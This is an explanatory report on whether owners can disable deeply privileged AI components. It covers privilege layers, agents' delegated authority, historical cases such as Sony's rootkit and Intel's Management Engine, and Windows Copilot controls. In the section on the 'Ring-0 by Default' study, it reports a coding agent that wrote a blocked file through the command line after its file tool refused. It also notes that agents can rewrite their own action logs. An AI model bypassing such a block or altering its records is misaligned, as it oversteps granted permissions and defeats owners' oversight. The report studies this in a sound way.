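# Should users be able to switch off AI components with deep system privileges?

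## What is a deeply privileged AI component, and what does disabling it mean?

Software companies now build artificial intelligence into operating systems and browsers. An operating system may come with an assistant that reads the screen, and a browser may include an agent that fills in forms and buys things. An *AI component* here means a model, assistant or agent, with its supporting services, that ships as part of a larger product. The computer's owner may never have asked for it, and people disagree about whether the owner should always be able to turn it off. Those in favour cite property, privacy and the harm that powerful software does when it fails. Vendors answer that some components protect the computer, and that anyone who takes over a user's account could turn off whatever the user can.

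Much of the disagreement depends on what "deeply privileged" and "off" mean. A component is *deeply privileged* if it can read or change most of a system, either because of the layer of the computer in which its code runs or because somebody has delegated authority to it. "Off" is even less precise, and can mean anything from hiding the component's icon to permanently removing it.

### The layers of a computer

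A computer's processor enforces levels of privilege that limit what each piece of software can do. Engineers draw these levels as concentric rings, numbered outward from ring 0, the most privileged.

Ordinary programs, such as a word processor or a game, run with limited privileges. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that on Windows, each program gets its own private range of memory addresses, so it cannot alter another program's data. It also cannot access the addresses reserved for the operating system. If it crashes, other programs and the operating system keep running.

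An administrator is a kind of account, not a processor ring. A program with administrator rights usually still runs as an ordinary program, but the operating system permits it to do much more. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists some of the tasks that need these rights on Windows, including installing and uninstalling applications, installing drivers, changing another person's account type and opening another user's folders. Microsoft does not promise a firm boundary between administrators and the kernel. Its security criteria count administrators as part of the trusted computing base, the parts on which the security of everything else depends. An administrator who can install a driver can put new code into the kernel.

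The *kernel* is the core of the operating system, and it controls memory, devices and all other programs. It runs in ring 0. On Windows, all kernel code shares a single range of addresses, so it lacks the isolation that protects ordinary programs from one another. A kernel driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's data, and one that crashes brings down the whole machine.

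*Firmware* sits below the operating system. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes it as software that gives low-level control of the hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the start-up of a modern PC into six phases. Firmware directs the first four, a small program called the bootloader runs the fifth, and the kernel starts only in the sixth. Ordinary anti-malware tools miss malicious code that gets in this early. *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on this kind of firmware, cites the early start as one reason the attacks are hard to detect and remove. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system does not remove the firmware.

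The kernel can end any ordinary program, but an ordinary program, including one meant to serve as an off switch, can end a kernel driver only if the kernel provides a way to do it.

### Power without the kernel

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, files, accounts or other programs, as well as producing text. It can run as an ordinary program in the outermost ring and still be one of the most powerful things on the computer.

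An AI agent gets its privileges partly by inheritance. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that when one program on Windows starts another, the new program receives the same access token, the record of what the user may do. An agent that a person launches can therefore normally open whatever that person can open, unless the system gives the agent its own account, as Windows has begun to do. The person then grants it more access, such as an email login, a saved payment card, or permission to move the mouse and read the screen.

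*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw and three similar agents, which are open-source assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with downloaded skills. OpenClaw agents need account credentials, local files and API keys (the passwords programs use to call online services). They act across email, calendars and the command line, and people have trusted them to control smart-home devices and trade stocks. They can do all this without a kernel driver. In many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access share one application-level trust zone, and no deeper layer reliably checks what passes between them.

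Agents in the cloud often acquire authority even less formally, without anyone having to grant each permission separately. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for what an agent inherits from the environment it runs in: access keys stored there, the right to execute commands, a route to internal services, and the ability to change a shared database.

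Sometimes the powerful code runs on a remote computer instead of the owner's machine. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent took actions there without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission elsewhere.

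A faulty graphics driver can crash a computer, but it doesn't have the user's bank login. An AI agent that does can empty the account even when every memory protection on the machine works as designed. Those protections keep programs apart from one another and from the kernel, but they do little about a program that acts with its user's own authority, because its requests look like the user's.

### What "Ring-0 by Default" found

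Li, Huang and colleagues measured this gap in *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026). They studied coding agents, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which write and run software on a developer's machine. Like operating systems, these agents manage files, start processes, load extensions and save their state between sessions, so the team examined how many of an operating system's mechanisms they have.

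Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard textbooks and searched product documentation, source code and research papers for a counterpart to each. Only 11 had a counterpart that works in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Another 26 existed in a weakened form, where the function is present but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that some other path avoids. The remaining 14 had changed their meaning. For instance, an agent can often rewrite the record of its own actions. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separation of privileges, limits on resources, ways to undo half-finished work, and tamper-proof logs. Li and colleagues concluded that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, "in effect at ring 0".

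These agents are ordinary programs, and the paper uses Ring 0 only as an analogy for what happens inside them. The user's request, the text of a web page and the contents of a downloaded extension all reach the same model and can all lead to actions with the same authority, as if every program on a PC ran in the kernel. Delegating part of a job to a sub-agent did not narrow that authority. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

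The counts deserve less weight than the pattern, because Li and colleagues assigned 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysing documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms by experiment. Of these, 16 matched the analysis, 7 needed a more precise description and 2 moved from "missing" to "weakened". The same experiments also showed limits on the agents' "full authority". In its default mode, Codex CLI works inside a sandbox that the kernel enforces, and Claude Code asks for approval before it writes outside the project. These limits apply to the whole agent. If a limit applies only to a single tool, the agent may get around it by using another. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote the file through the command line instead, four times after the file tool had blocked it.

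Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents from their study because they judged those agents more tightly controlled. But they reported a similar lack of internal separation in the four assistants they did examine, all of which mix trusted and untrusted data in one shared context. Neither they nor the team that studied coding agents tested an assistant built into an operating system. The vendor of such an assistant could in principle do better, because it also controls the kernel.

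### Six meanings of "off"

Suppose a laptop comes with an assistant called Porter. It has a taskbar icon and a background service that starts with the laptop and keeps an index of the owner's documents. The disk holds a small AI model and a file of notes about the owner's habits. Porter has a login token for her email and her payment card details, and a scheduled job pays her bills every Monday. The vendor keeps copies of her conversations on its servers. Real agents have most of these parts. Pirch and colleagues describe memory files, credentials and permissions that persist between sessions, and timed jobs that start the agent when no one is present. One Monday, the owner wants to switch Porter off when it has paid three of her five bills.

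She can *hide* it, which removes the icon but gives her no control over the component. Hiding Porter changes nothing on the disk. It still pays the fourth and fifth bills, and the index keeps growing.

She can *stop the task*, which ends the payments after the third bill if the command reaches the process making them. Li and colleagues found a product that reported a successful stop while the process kept running. Stopping the task doesn't reverse the three payments already made. The background service also keeps running and the schedule stays in place, so Porter will start again next Monday.

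*Disabling* Porter means keeping it from running until someone with authority turns it back on. The service doesn't start with the laptop, and the Monday job doesn't run. But everything Porter had is still there: the model, the index, the notes, the token and the card. The email provider would still accept the token from any program that had a copy, including one on the vendor's servers. If Porter is re-enabled, it has all its old powers again.

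The next step is to *revoke permissions and credentials*, which directly withdraws the delegated authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an analysis of agents as their users' proxies, proposes that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated execution and, where the rules provide for it, trigger duties to delete data or limit how long a company keeps it. The email provider then rejects Porter's token, and Porter can no longer use the card. The program files, the index and the notes remain on the disk, and messages that Porter has already read may remain on the vendor's servers.

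Products do not always let users revoke access they have granted. In Michael and Roesner's tests, a user who had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions began without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were uninstalling the app or, where available, using the operating system's own features. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

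*Removing* Porter means deleting its service, model and schedule, and, if the uninstaller is thorough, its index and notes. It is hard to check that everything is gone. Li and colleagues deleted an agent's memory file and found that the note survived because the session transcript already contained a copy. Removal also affects only the laptop. If the owner didn't revoke Porter's access first, its token for her email account is still valid, and the vendor still has her conversations.

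Last, she can *prevent its return*. The next system update may reinstall Porter, perhaps with its default settings, which would undo the removal. Preventing this takes a standing rule that the updater follows, or a version of the operating system that does not contain Porter. After that, nothing of Porter runs on the laptop, and the only trace of it there may be the rule itself. Any data the vendor stored elsewhere has to be dealt with separately. The rule also works only as long as the updater follows it, and the vendor controls the updater.

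The six steps are in rough order of strength, but a person need not take them in order. Someone who likes Porter's help with letters might revoke the payment card and leave everything else in place. When an agent's power comes mostly from delegated authority, that one revocation can improve safety more than disabling a harmless part of the program.

### Whose hand is on the switch

"The user" can be several people, and each of them can reach different steps.

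A *standard user* has an account without administrator rights, like a teenager on a family laptop. She can usually hide Porter and stop its task, but uninstalling it is on Microsoft's list of administrator tasks. She can still cancel the token through her own email provider, because that authority came from her, not the laptop. *Delegation Rights* calls for an account holder to be able to end the agent's authority without giving up the account.

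The *device owner* has final authority over the machine and, at home, normally also holds the administrator account. Microsoft's criteria state that "Administrators are in control of the security of a device". Controlling the firmware takes the owner more effort. Secure Boot, the firmware feature that decides which software may start the computer, has a single platform key as its highest authority, and in a configuration the NSA describes as normal, the system vendor has set that key. Owners may rely on Microsoft's judgement of which boot software to trust or customise the settings themselves, though the NSA warns that custom settings can be hard to configure and maintain.

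At work, the owner is usually the employer, and a *workplace administrator* acts on its behalf. The employee is then a standard user. The administrator can disable a component on every laptop in the firm, or keep it running on all of them even if employees object.

The *vendor* can control a component without an account on the machine. It writes the updates, so it largely decides whether a removed component comes back, and it can shut down the server-side part of an assistant for every customer at once. The *state* rarely acts on the device directly. Instead, it requires a vendor to provide a switch, or orders a vendor or an employer to turn something off or leave it on.

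An intruder who gains administrator rights can switch off any component that an administrator can. Microsoft warns that attackers frequently abuse those rights to disable security features without the user's knowledge.

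## What happened when earlier privileged software could not be removed?

Disputes over software that people could not remove are older than today's AI components. Four of the best known concerned a web browser, copy protection on music CDs, a second computer inside Intel's chipsets, and a government phone app. Critics of each wanted a way to turn it off or keep it off the device. The reasons for refusing varied widely, and some were much better than others.

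### Internet Explorer and Windows

In Windows 95, people could uninstall Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, through the Add/Remove Programs list. Microsoft left it off that list in Windows 98. It also put code for web browsing into the same files as code that Windows needed for other jobs, so deleting those files would cripple the operating system.

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the US government and a group of states argued that Microsoft was protecting its Windows monopoly from Netscape Navigator, a rival browser that might one day have let programs run without Windows. Computer makers were central to the argument. They could not remove Internet Explorer from their machines, so a maker that added Navigator had to test both browsers and answer calls from customers confused by having two. Many makers avoided this expense by shipping only Internet Explorer.

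Microsoft replied that the browser was part of Windows. Other parts of the system and other companies' programs used the same code, so Microsoft argued that there was no separate product to remove. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who testified for the government, wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98 and left the rest working. The program deleted only a small fraction of the code, and Microsoft objected that Internet Explorer was still there. The trial judge sided with Felten.

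In June 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that judges should be sceptical of claims that a product's design harms competition, then examined Microsoft's design choices one at a time. It ruled that leaving the browser off the Add/Remove list was unlawful, because this discouraged computer makers from installing rival browsers and Microsoft offered no technical reason for it. Mixing the browser's code with Windows code was also unlawful. Microsoft had made general claims about the benefits of integration but had not backed them up. Microsoft denied mixing the code, but the testimony conflicted and the court let stand the trial judge's finding that it had.

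Microsoft won on another design choice, which made Windows 98 sometimes open Internet Explorer even when the user had picked a different default browser. Microsoft explained that the Windows help system and its update service relied on features that Navigator lacked, and the government did not rebut this.

The court therefore accepted a technical justification when Microsoft tied it to particular functions. This is a useful test for any vendor that calls a component inseparable from its product, especially since the vendor may have created the dependence itself. The ruling was narrower than a right to uninstall, because it applied to a monopolist and protected competition between browsers. Owners' control of their machines mattered only as a means of protecting that competition.

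The remedy was narrower still. Under the final judgment of 2002, Microsoft had to let computer makers and users remove the icons and menu entries that led to its browser, but the code could stay. Of the six meanings of "off", this remedy provided only hiding. Massachusetts wanted Microsoft to make the code removable, but lost on appeal in 2004.

### Sony BMG's hidden copy protection

Felten was soon studying software that was much harder to find. In October 2005 Mark Russinovich, an independent Windows expert, ran a routine security scan on one of his own computers and found what looked like a rootkit, software that hides the signs of an intrusion. He traced it to a music CD from the record company Sony BMG, as Felten and Halderman recount in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*.

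The disc carried a copy-protection program called XCP, made by the company First4Internet. When someone played the disc on a Windows PC, XCP installed a driver in the kernel. Whenever another program requested a list of files or running processes from Windows, the driver removed every entry whose name began with "$sys$". XCP's own files had such names, which hid them from the owner and ordinary antivirus software.

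The driver did not check whose files it was hiding, so any malicious program could become invisible on these computers by giving its files the same prefix. Virus writers soon did so. Sony BMG then suspended production of XCP discs, calling this a "precautionary measure", according to *Sony Shipping Spyware from SunnComm, Too*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The company still defended copy protection in general. It also maintained that it had not meant to distribute a rootkit, as MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) reported.

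XCP was difficult to remove, even for an expert. When Russinovich deleted its files by hand, his CD drive stopped working, because XCP had placed its own driver between Windows and the drive. Sony BMG then offered an uninstaller through a web page. It added a component to the user's browser that could fetch and run the removal code, but the component did not check that its instructions came from Sony BMG, and it stayed on the computer afterwards. In *Sony's Web-Based Uninstaller Opens a Big Security Hole; Sony to Recall Discs*, Halderman and Felten confirmed that any web page the user visited could use the component to install and run any code. They judged this a far greater risk than the original rootkit.

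Some Sony BMG discs used a different program, MediaMax, which installed more than 12 megabytes of software before showing the licence agreement and came with no uninstaller. Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005) reported that the MediaMax driver could end up running permanently on the computers of people who had refused the licence.

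The affair led to class actions and the recall of millions of discs, according to the abstract of a later paper by Halderman and Felten that Schneier (2006) reproduced in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. Under the class settlement, buyers could exchange XCP discs for clean ones and claim free downloads or a small payment. Sony BMG also settled with a number of states and, in 2007, with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC settlement barred the company from installing software without consent and required it to provide a reasonable way to uninstall any software it installed.

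No one argued that XCP made the owner's computer safer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told MIT Technology Review that systems built to protect "something from the user" have very bad security. That was true of XCP because the concealment that stopped owners from removing it also stopped them from finding malware. The failed uninstaller is also a warning for people who want off switches, because an uninstaller needs a great deal of power over the machine to remove a kernel driver, and a carelessly built one can give strangers that power.

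### The Intel Management Engine

Most Intel chipsets since 2008 have contained the Management Engine, a small computer with its own processor and operating system. It sits in the chip that carries almost all communication between the main processor and other devices. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by the Moscow security firm Positive Technologies, states that this position gives it access to almost all the data on the computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, listed the system memory, screen, keyboard and network among the things it can reach directly. PC Perspective (2017) described its privilege level as "ring -3" because it has more power than the kernel, which runs in ring 0, and even the ordinary firmware. It runs only code that Intel has signed, and Intel keeps that code secret.

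Intel describes the same isolation as a safeguard. *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security Technical White Paper* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes three jobs for the engine, which Intel now calls CSME. It helps start the machine, for example by setting the clocks and loading the power controller's firmware. It lets companies manage their computers remotely, even those that are switched off, if they have power and a network connection. It also supports security features, including disk encryption and Boot Guard, which checks that the start-up code is genuine. The white paper also lists hardware support for copy protection, which EFF regarded as working against the user.

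#### The flaw of May 2017

On May 1, 2017, Intel disclosed a critical flaw in Active Management Technology (AMT), the remote-management software that runs on the engine. An attacker could bypass AMT's password check and gain the powers of a company's IT department, including controlling the screen as if sitting at the machine and starting or installing a different operating system. These powers did not include reading the computer's memory directly.

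The network attack worked only if AMT was enabled and provisioned, meaning that someone had set it up to accept remote commands. EFF noted that computers commonly shipped with AMT enabled but not provisioned, and Intel (2017) stated that consumer PCs with consumer firmware were not affected. But on Windows machines with a particular Intel service installed, a local user without administrator rights could provision AMT and then take control. A company that had never used AMT could still be exposed, because the feature was installed and an intruder could set it up.

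Intel wrote a fix, but owners had to get it from their PC's manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel's Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* warned that some manufacturers might not update machines more than a few years old. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the flaw as actively exploited in a February 2025 assessment, reproduced in GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2017-5689* (2017).

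#### What EFF asked for

AMT already had an off switch, and EFF advised organisations to use it. Its complaint was about the rest of the engine. AMT was one of several modules, a bug in another could be as bad or worse, and Intel gave owners no way to limit the engine as a whole. EFF made four demands:

1. Intel should document the modules that come preinstalled on the engine.
2. Customers should have a way to audit the code for flaws.
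3. Intel should offer a supported way to disable the engine. If that was impossible, owners should be able to install a minimal version of its firmware that the community could inspect.
4. Where other security features such as Boot Guard need the engine, owners should have a version that performs those functions and nothing else, or a supported way to choose the modules.

EFF's case for disabling the whole engine rested partly on prediction, since the flaw it was responding to was in a module that people could already turn off. The prediction proved correct in November 2017, when Intel confirmed serious flaws in the engine itself that also affected machines without AMT. In its fourth demand, EFF also anticipated Intel's best argument. If a component does one job the owner needs and several the owner doesn't, the vendor can separate them.

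#### The unofficial tool

Some owners had already tried to disable the engine themselves. On the oldest versions, they could remove its firmware completely. From about 2008, a PC without valid engine firmware would shut down after 30 minutes. The free tool *me_cleaner*, by the developer corna, avoids this shutdown by deleting most of the firmware but keeping the modules needed to start the machine. On one generation of chips, it cuts the firmware from as much as 5 megabytes to about 90 kilobytes. The engine still runs while the computer starts, but does little afterwards.

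To use the tool, the owner often has to attach a separate hardware programmer to the chip that stores the firmware, because the operating system usually can't write to the firmware itself. Some machines fail to boot afterward. EFF warned that the tool could "brick" a computer, leaving it useless, and recommended it only to experts.

#### The setting made for a government programme

In August 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies found that the engine already had a kind of off switch. Intel gives motherboard makers software for configuring the engine, and copies had reached the internet. The researchers noticed a setting in the software's files with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable", which referred to a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). When they turned the setting on, the engine stopped responding to commands from the operating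 system.

They traced this to the engine's first program, which prepares the hardware and normally then starts the engine's other programs. With the setting on, the program still prepares the hardware but then waits in a loop until the computer restarts or shuts down. The main functions never start, and the team found no code that would let the engine leave this state on its own.

Intel confirmed that the setting was connected to the government programme. It said that equipment manufacturers had asked for the change to support a customer's evaluation of the programme, and that the setting had gone through only limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration". Intel gave the same statement to the researchers and to The Register for *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017).

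The engine is only partly disabled in this state, because its start-up code still runs. Positive Technologies acknowledged that the setting gives no protection against flaws in that code. The developer Pearson (2017) objected that the engine was only limited and that the remaining code was still open to attack, in a thread titled *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* on the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source firmware project. None of the known ways of disabling the engine prevented attacks on the flaws that Intel had confirmed that November. Positive Technologies also could not determine how the setting affected Boot Guard, so an owner who used it might have been unknowingly giving up a protection.

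Some large customers could buy computers with Intel's Management Engine already disabled. In December 2017, shoppers noticed that Dell was offering three models with the engine "inoperable" for about $20 extra. Dell told PC Perspective that it had listed the option publicly by mistake. It had provided the service to selected commercial customers for years, but not to the general public, because disabling the engine could also disable other functions.

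#### Is there a supported switch now?

Some computers let the user disable the Intel Management Engine. HP's manual for its Z4 G4 workstation describes a setting that does this, and advises turning the engine back on from time to time to install firmware updates. Dasharo, a firmware distribution based on coreboot, offers two ways to disable the engine from a menu, one of which uses the setting found in 2017. *What is the Intel Management Engine?*, from the Linux computer maker System76, says that the engine is usually off by default on the company's open-firmware machines.

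These switches have drawbacks. According to Dasharo, a newer low-power sleep mode doesn't work properly with the engine off. System76 (2023) had to leave the engine on for a time because a bug forced its laptops to use that mode, and it turned the engine off again after fixing the bug. On some of its models with proprietary firmware, owners had to disable the engine again after an update.

Intel's position is less clear. Star Labs' *The Intel Management Engine*, a support page from another Linux computer maker, says that Intel later introduced an official method for disabling the engine, which Star Labs uses. A coreboot change by the developer Banik partly supports this, citing an Intel guide for firmware writers that refers to a state in which software has temporarily disabled the engine. But when coreboot developers added such a mode for older laptops, they noted in coreboot's *sb/intel/bd82x6x*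 that Intel had published no documentation for it, and they relied on commands that Positive Technologies had worked out. So Intel seems to support disabling by manufacturers, and whether an owner gets a switch depends on who made the computer. No one can remove the engine entirely, because a modern Intel machine won't start without it.

PC makers have met part of EFF's third demand. EFF's idea of a minimal, inspectable firmware is still the better answer to the Boot Guard problem, because a single switch makes the owner either keep everything or lose some protections.

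### India's order on Sanchar Saathi

In November 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications gave manufacturers and importers 90 days to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a state-run app, on all new phones for sale in India. It also told them to try to add the app, through software updates, to phones already on their way to shops. People use the app to block stolen phones, report suspected fraud and check that a second-hand handset is genuine.

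The order required the app to be easy to find when the owner first set up the phone, and required manufacturers to make sure its functions were not "disabled or restricted". Many people took this to mean that owners could not delete it. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said on December 2 that they could. He read the clause as stopping manufacturers from shipping a version with disabled or limited functions, not as binding users. The wording allows that reading, but the order gave owners no explicit right to remove the app, and a manufacturer afraid of breaking the rule might well have blocked removal.

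Opposition politicians called the order a tool for surveillance. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argued that an app owners could not disable would almost certainly need system-level access, like the apps that phone makers build in. The rule against removal would therefore turn an ordinary app into a deeply privileged one. Critics also worried that the government could use later updates to add functions to an app on every phone, and that owners who objected would be unable to remove or disable it. Reuters reported that Apple did not plan to comply.

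The government withdrew the requirement on December 3, less than a week after issuing it. It said the app was already popular, with 14 million downloads, and no longer needed a mandate. That explanation weakens the case for the original order, because it suggests the app could reach people who wanted it without compulsion. No court ruled on the order, and it ended too soon to show whether the feared surveillance would happen. The episode shows why a rule about "disabling" software should say whom it binds and whether the owner may still delete the software.

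### Secrecy, security, market power and the state

Sony BMG's program depended on secrecy, so owners would have had to be told about it before an off switch could help them. Intel never hid that its engine existed, but it kept the code and the 2017 setting from the public, so even experts who turned the engine off could not be sure what they were losing.

Only Intel had a strong security argument for keeping part of its component running, because the machine needs the Management Engine to start and some owners rely on Boot Guard. This argument covers the start-up and security functions but not remote management on a home laptop. Microsoft's defence of its browser likewise succeeded for some functions and failed for others. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed that even a component with a real security purpose can do great damage without an attacker.

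Whether users could get an off switch depended on market power. Selected Dell customers could ask for a PC with Intel's Management Engine disabled, when most buyers did not know the option existed. Switching to a competitor helped unhappy owners only if its product lacked the same component, and nearly every Intel PC contained the engine. Microsoft broke the law by using its control of Windows to hold back rival browsers. Some newer laws give people a right to uninstall certain preinstalled apps without first requiring a monopoly trial like Microsoft's.

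A government can require an app on every brand of phone, so that buyers cannot avoid it by choosing another manufacturer. India's order would have applied to every phone maker, and a company that wanted to leave the app out would have had to defy the government or leave the market. Owners' protection then depended on public opposition and on whether companies would refuse, because no manufacturer could safely promise to keep an off switch on the phone.

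## How far can people switch off the AI in today's computers, browsers and agents?

As of early December 2026, people can disable or remove much of the AI that comes with their computers and browsers, but how much depends on the product, the edition and sometimes the country. AI that acts on a person's behalf is often harder to switch off than AI that only chats. Home users of Windows, for example, can uninstall the Copilot chat app but have no official way to turn off the AI agent in the Settings app. Vendors also keep changing the controls. Between March and June 2026, Microsoft paused the automatic installation of one of its Copilot apps and then resumed it.

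### Removing Copilot from Windows

Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, and for most of 2026 two different apps had the name. Microsoft Copilot was a general chat assistant for consumers, while Microsoft 365 Copilot worked with Word, Excel and the company's other office programs. In the spring and early summer, some headlines were about Microsoft letting people remove Copilot and others were about Microsoft forcing it onto their PCs, and both were right because they referred to different apps.

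The consumer Copilot app is easy to remove by hand because Windows treats it as an ordinary app and includes the option to remove it in the list of installed apps (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 now lets you remove Microsoft Copilot app with Group Policy*, May 2026).

A company with thousands of PCs needs to remove the consumer Copilot app centrally, and on April 14, 2026, Microsoft made a policy setting for this broadly available. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), the setting removes the app only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also on the device, the user did not install the consumer app herself, and nobody has launched the consumer app in the last 28 days. Users can reinstall it afterwards.

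These conditions make the policy a weak off switch. An administrator can't use it to remove Copilot for someone who opens it every week, and a PC that loses one Copilot app still has the other. Even an accidental launch presumably restarts the 28 days, and that is easy to do on a keyboard with a Copilot key. The key opens Copilot by default where the assistant is available, according to Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, a reference list of the AI settings that administrators can control. Microsoft said the policy was meant to leave each device with a single Copilot app, and the conditions suit that purpose better than they suit the needs of a company that wants no Copilot at all.

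In a notice last updated on June 15, 2026, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it would resume automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on business PCs that month and finish by mid-July. It had planned to do this from late 2025 but stopped in March 2026 because of a technical problem, according to Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* (2026). The app would go onto Windows devices that already had Microsoft's desktop office programs. Administrators could opt out for their organisation, but the notice offered employees no opt-out. The notice also exempted the European Economic Area, where EU law gives people more say over preinstalled software.

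Microsoft then began to remove Copilot from some parts of Windows. It had been testing Ask Copilot, a replacement for the taskbar's search box that could also start a conversation with the assistant. On August 18, Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reported that the company had temporarily withdrawn it, citing user feedback and a plan to merge the two Copilot apps. In October, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*, Microsoft removed several Copilot commands for OneDrive files, including one that summarised them, from the right-click menu. Both changes are closer to hiding Copilot than to disabling it, because they removed ways of reaching the assistant but left it in place. Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year* reported that Microsoft also planned to add Copilot to Windows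 search and promised to make it optional.

Copilot gained new powers while the menus shrank. *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features* (Giret, 2026), published on September 25, describes a merged app that combines chat, coding and agent functions. One of these functions, Copilot Cowork, can take actions for the user. An October 12 tutorial on the Windows 11 Forum, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), explains how to allow or prevent automatic actions for one account or for everyone on the PC. That setting matters more than a missing menu item to someone worried about what Copilot might do.

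The April policy works only where both of the old apps are present, so administrators will presumably need a new rule to remove the merged app.

### Which edition of Windows?

The AI components in Windows other than Copilot have separate controls. Many of these controls are policies, which an administrator can enforce and a user cannot override, and Microsoft doesn't offer all of them in every edition. On October 4, 2026, shortly after Microsoft released Windows 11 version 26H2, the Japanese site ソフトアンテナ summarised a Neowin report on what each edition allows (*Windows 11のAI機能、Home/Proではどこまでオフにできる？*). The details below combine that summary with Microsoft's own reference list.

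| Component | What it does | What the policy can do | Editions with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Saves snapshots of the screen for the user to search later | Remove the component and delete its snapshots | Pro, Enterprise, Education |
| Image tools in Paint | Generate pictures or fill in parts of them | Disable | Pro, Enterprise, Education |
| Click to Do | Analyses a screenshot and suggests actions | Disable | Pro, Enterprise, Education |
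| Settings agent | Finds or changes settings in response to ordinary language | Disable | Enterprise, Education |
| Agent connectors | Let AI agents reach apps, files and system tools | Disable, or force on | Enterprise, Education |

Recall has the most thorough off switch in the table. When an administrator disallows it, Windows deletes the program files and any saved snapshots, and a restart completes the removal. Administrators can't turn on snapshots for other users, because each user has to opt in. The Japanese article attributes Recall's stronger controls to the public outcry it caused.

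Windows Home, the edition on many household PCs, has no policy editor, so its users depend on the switches Microsoft puts in the Settings app. None of these turns off the Settings agent. Pro users have a policy editor but no policy for this agent, and adding the registry entry by hand doesn't work either. Many of the newest AI features run only on Copilot+ PCs, which need a fast AI processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and this reduces the number of people affected. Even large organisations may have to wait for some controls, because Microsoft lists the policies for Click to Do, the Settings agent and the connectors as applying only to preview builds.

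The lack of a control over connectors matters more than the lack of one over the Settings agent, because a connector can give an agent access to a user's data. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. The policy for connectors can leave the choice to the user, force connectors off, or force them on, so an employer can use it to protect staff from connectors or to stop staff from refusing them.

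Some people prefer to remove all the AI features at once with an unofficial tool. Chipp.in's *Remove Windows AI takes care of all AI features in Windows 11* (2025) covered one such script and suggested that cautious users check and edit it first, since such tools can have side effects that Microsoft doesn't support.

### The agent workspace

Microsoft has built more careful controls for agents that operate Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps to organise files or send emails. The agent runs in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the user can keep working while it runs.

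The agent also has its own account, without administrator rights, so Windows can give it narrower permissions than the user has and record its actions separately.

Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features*, last updated on December 5, 2025, describes a setting that lets Windows create the accounts and workspaces that agents use. The setting contains no AI itself. It is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so turns it on for every account on the device, including children's accounts on a family computer.

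Within the workspace, an agent can ask for access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, the agent could read and change files in these folders once the feature was on, and preventing this meant turning the whole feature off. By December 2025, newer preview builds asked for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

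This is an improvement, because she can now revoke one agent's access without changing another's. But she can only allow or refuse access to all six folders together, and many people keep nearly everything they care about in Documents and on the Desktop. An agent without access to the six folders can still open public folders that every account on the PC can read, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

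In the workspace, a user can stop the agent in the middle of a task by taking over from it, or revoke its access to files. An administrator can go further and disable workspaces for the whole device. In the preview, Windows on some company PCs left behind profiles it had created for agents after the conversation with Copilot had closed. Active conversations also kept the computer from going to sleep and could trigger a warning at shutdown that "someone else" was still using the PC. Users had to quit Copilot to fix this.

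The workspace appears to be still in preview. Microsoft's policy list, which is recent enough to include the April 2026 Copilot policy, limits the control for workspaces to preview builds. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) also leaves the workspace out of the features that version turns on by default for businesses. This omission is weaker evidence, because Microsoft adds many features through monthly updates rather than the annual release.

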